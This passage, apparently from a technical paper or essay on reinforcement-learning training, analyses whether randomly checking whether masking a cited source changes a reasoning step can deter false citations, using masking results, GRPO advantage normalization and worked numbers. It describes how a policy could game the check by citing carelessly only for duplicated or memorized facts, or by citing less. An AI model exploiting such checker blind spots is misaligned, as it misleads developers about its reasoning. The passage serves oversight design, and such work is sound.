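Yuan and colleagues' results give a rough value of *f* for a check that flags a step when removing its cited source leaves it unchanged. When the listed evidence was masked, 86% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers stayed correct if the input contained another copy of the fact, and 16% did if it didn't. In one benchmark, 19.5% of questions had a copy. If the same rates apply to steps, *f* is 0.195 × 0.86 + 0.805 × 0.16, or about 0.30. In another benchmark, 28% of questions had a copy, which would make *f* about 0.36. These estimates are rough because they come from answers to selected questions, and some of the answers that stayed correct may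 not have relied on the document at all.

Suppose, for example, that *b* is 0.1, *L* is 1, *d* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3. The condition becomes 0.6 × *q* > 0.1, so the program must check more than one step in six. It could do this by checking every step in one rollout out of five. For 8,000 rollouts, this takes 17,600 scoring passes with the whole-text method or 65,600 with the step-by-step method.

But *f* is higher than average when a step's evidence has a copy. It is 0.86 for these steps, so *d* − *f* is only 0.04. Even checking every such step would give 0.04, which is below 0.1, so false citations would still raise the policy's expected reward. The policy can detect which facts appear more than once, and it could learn to cite carelessly only for those. The same problem arises with facts it has memorized.

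Honest steps also lose reward. With one rollout in five checked, an honest step loses 0.2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.06 on average, so ten honest steps lose 0.6, more than half the reward for a correct answer if that reward is 1. Across 8,000 honest rollouts of that length, there would be about 4,800 undeserved penalties. Steps whose evidence is duplicated elsewhere would lose 0.17 each on average, and the others 0.03. The policy could avoid these losses by citing less, writing fewer steps, or not using facts that several sources confirm, which are often the most reliable ones.

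Making the checks rarer and the penalty larger does not solve this. At the point where deterrence begins, *q* × *L* equals *b* / (*d* − *f*), so an honest step loses

*b × f / (d − f)*

on average, or 0.05 in the example, however the developer divides the burden between *q* and *L*. Only a better check lowers this cost. When Yuan and colleagues also masked the copies that their detector found, survival with a copy present fell from 86% to 38%. In the example, *d* − *f* for such steps rises to 0.52, and checking one rollout in five gives 0.104, just enough to deter. The price is extra work for a model that has to describe each fact, search for possible copies and verify them.

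The condition also assumes that the policy is trained on raw rewards, but GRPO scales them by the standard deviation within each group. Suppose half the answers in a group contain a false citation and their rewards are otherwise equal. If the program doesn't check the group, the answers with false citations get an advantage of +1, however small *b* is. If it checks every answer without error and *L* is larger than *b*, they get −1, however large *L* is. Their average advantage is therefore negative only if the program checks more than half of the groups.

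Checking individual rollouts leaves a similar gap. If one rollout in five is checked, all four false citations in a group go unchecked 41% of the time, and the policy then learns from them. A developer relying on rare checks could subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by its spread, so that a large penalty keeps its full weight.
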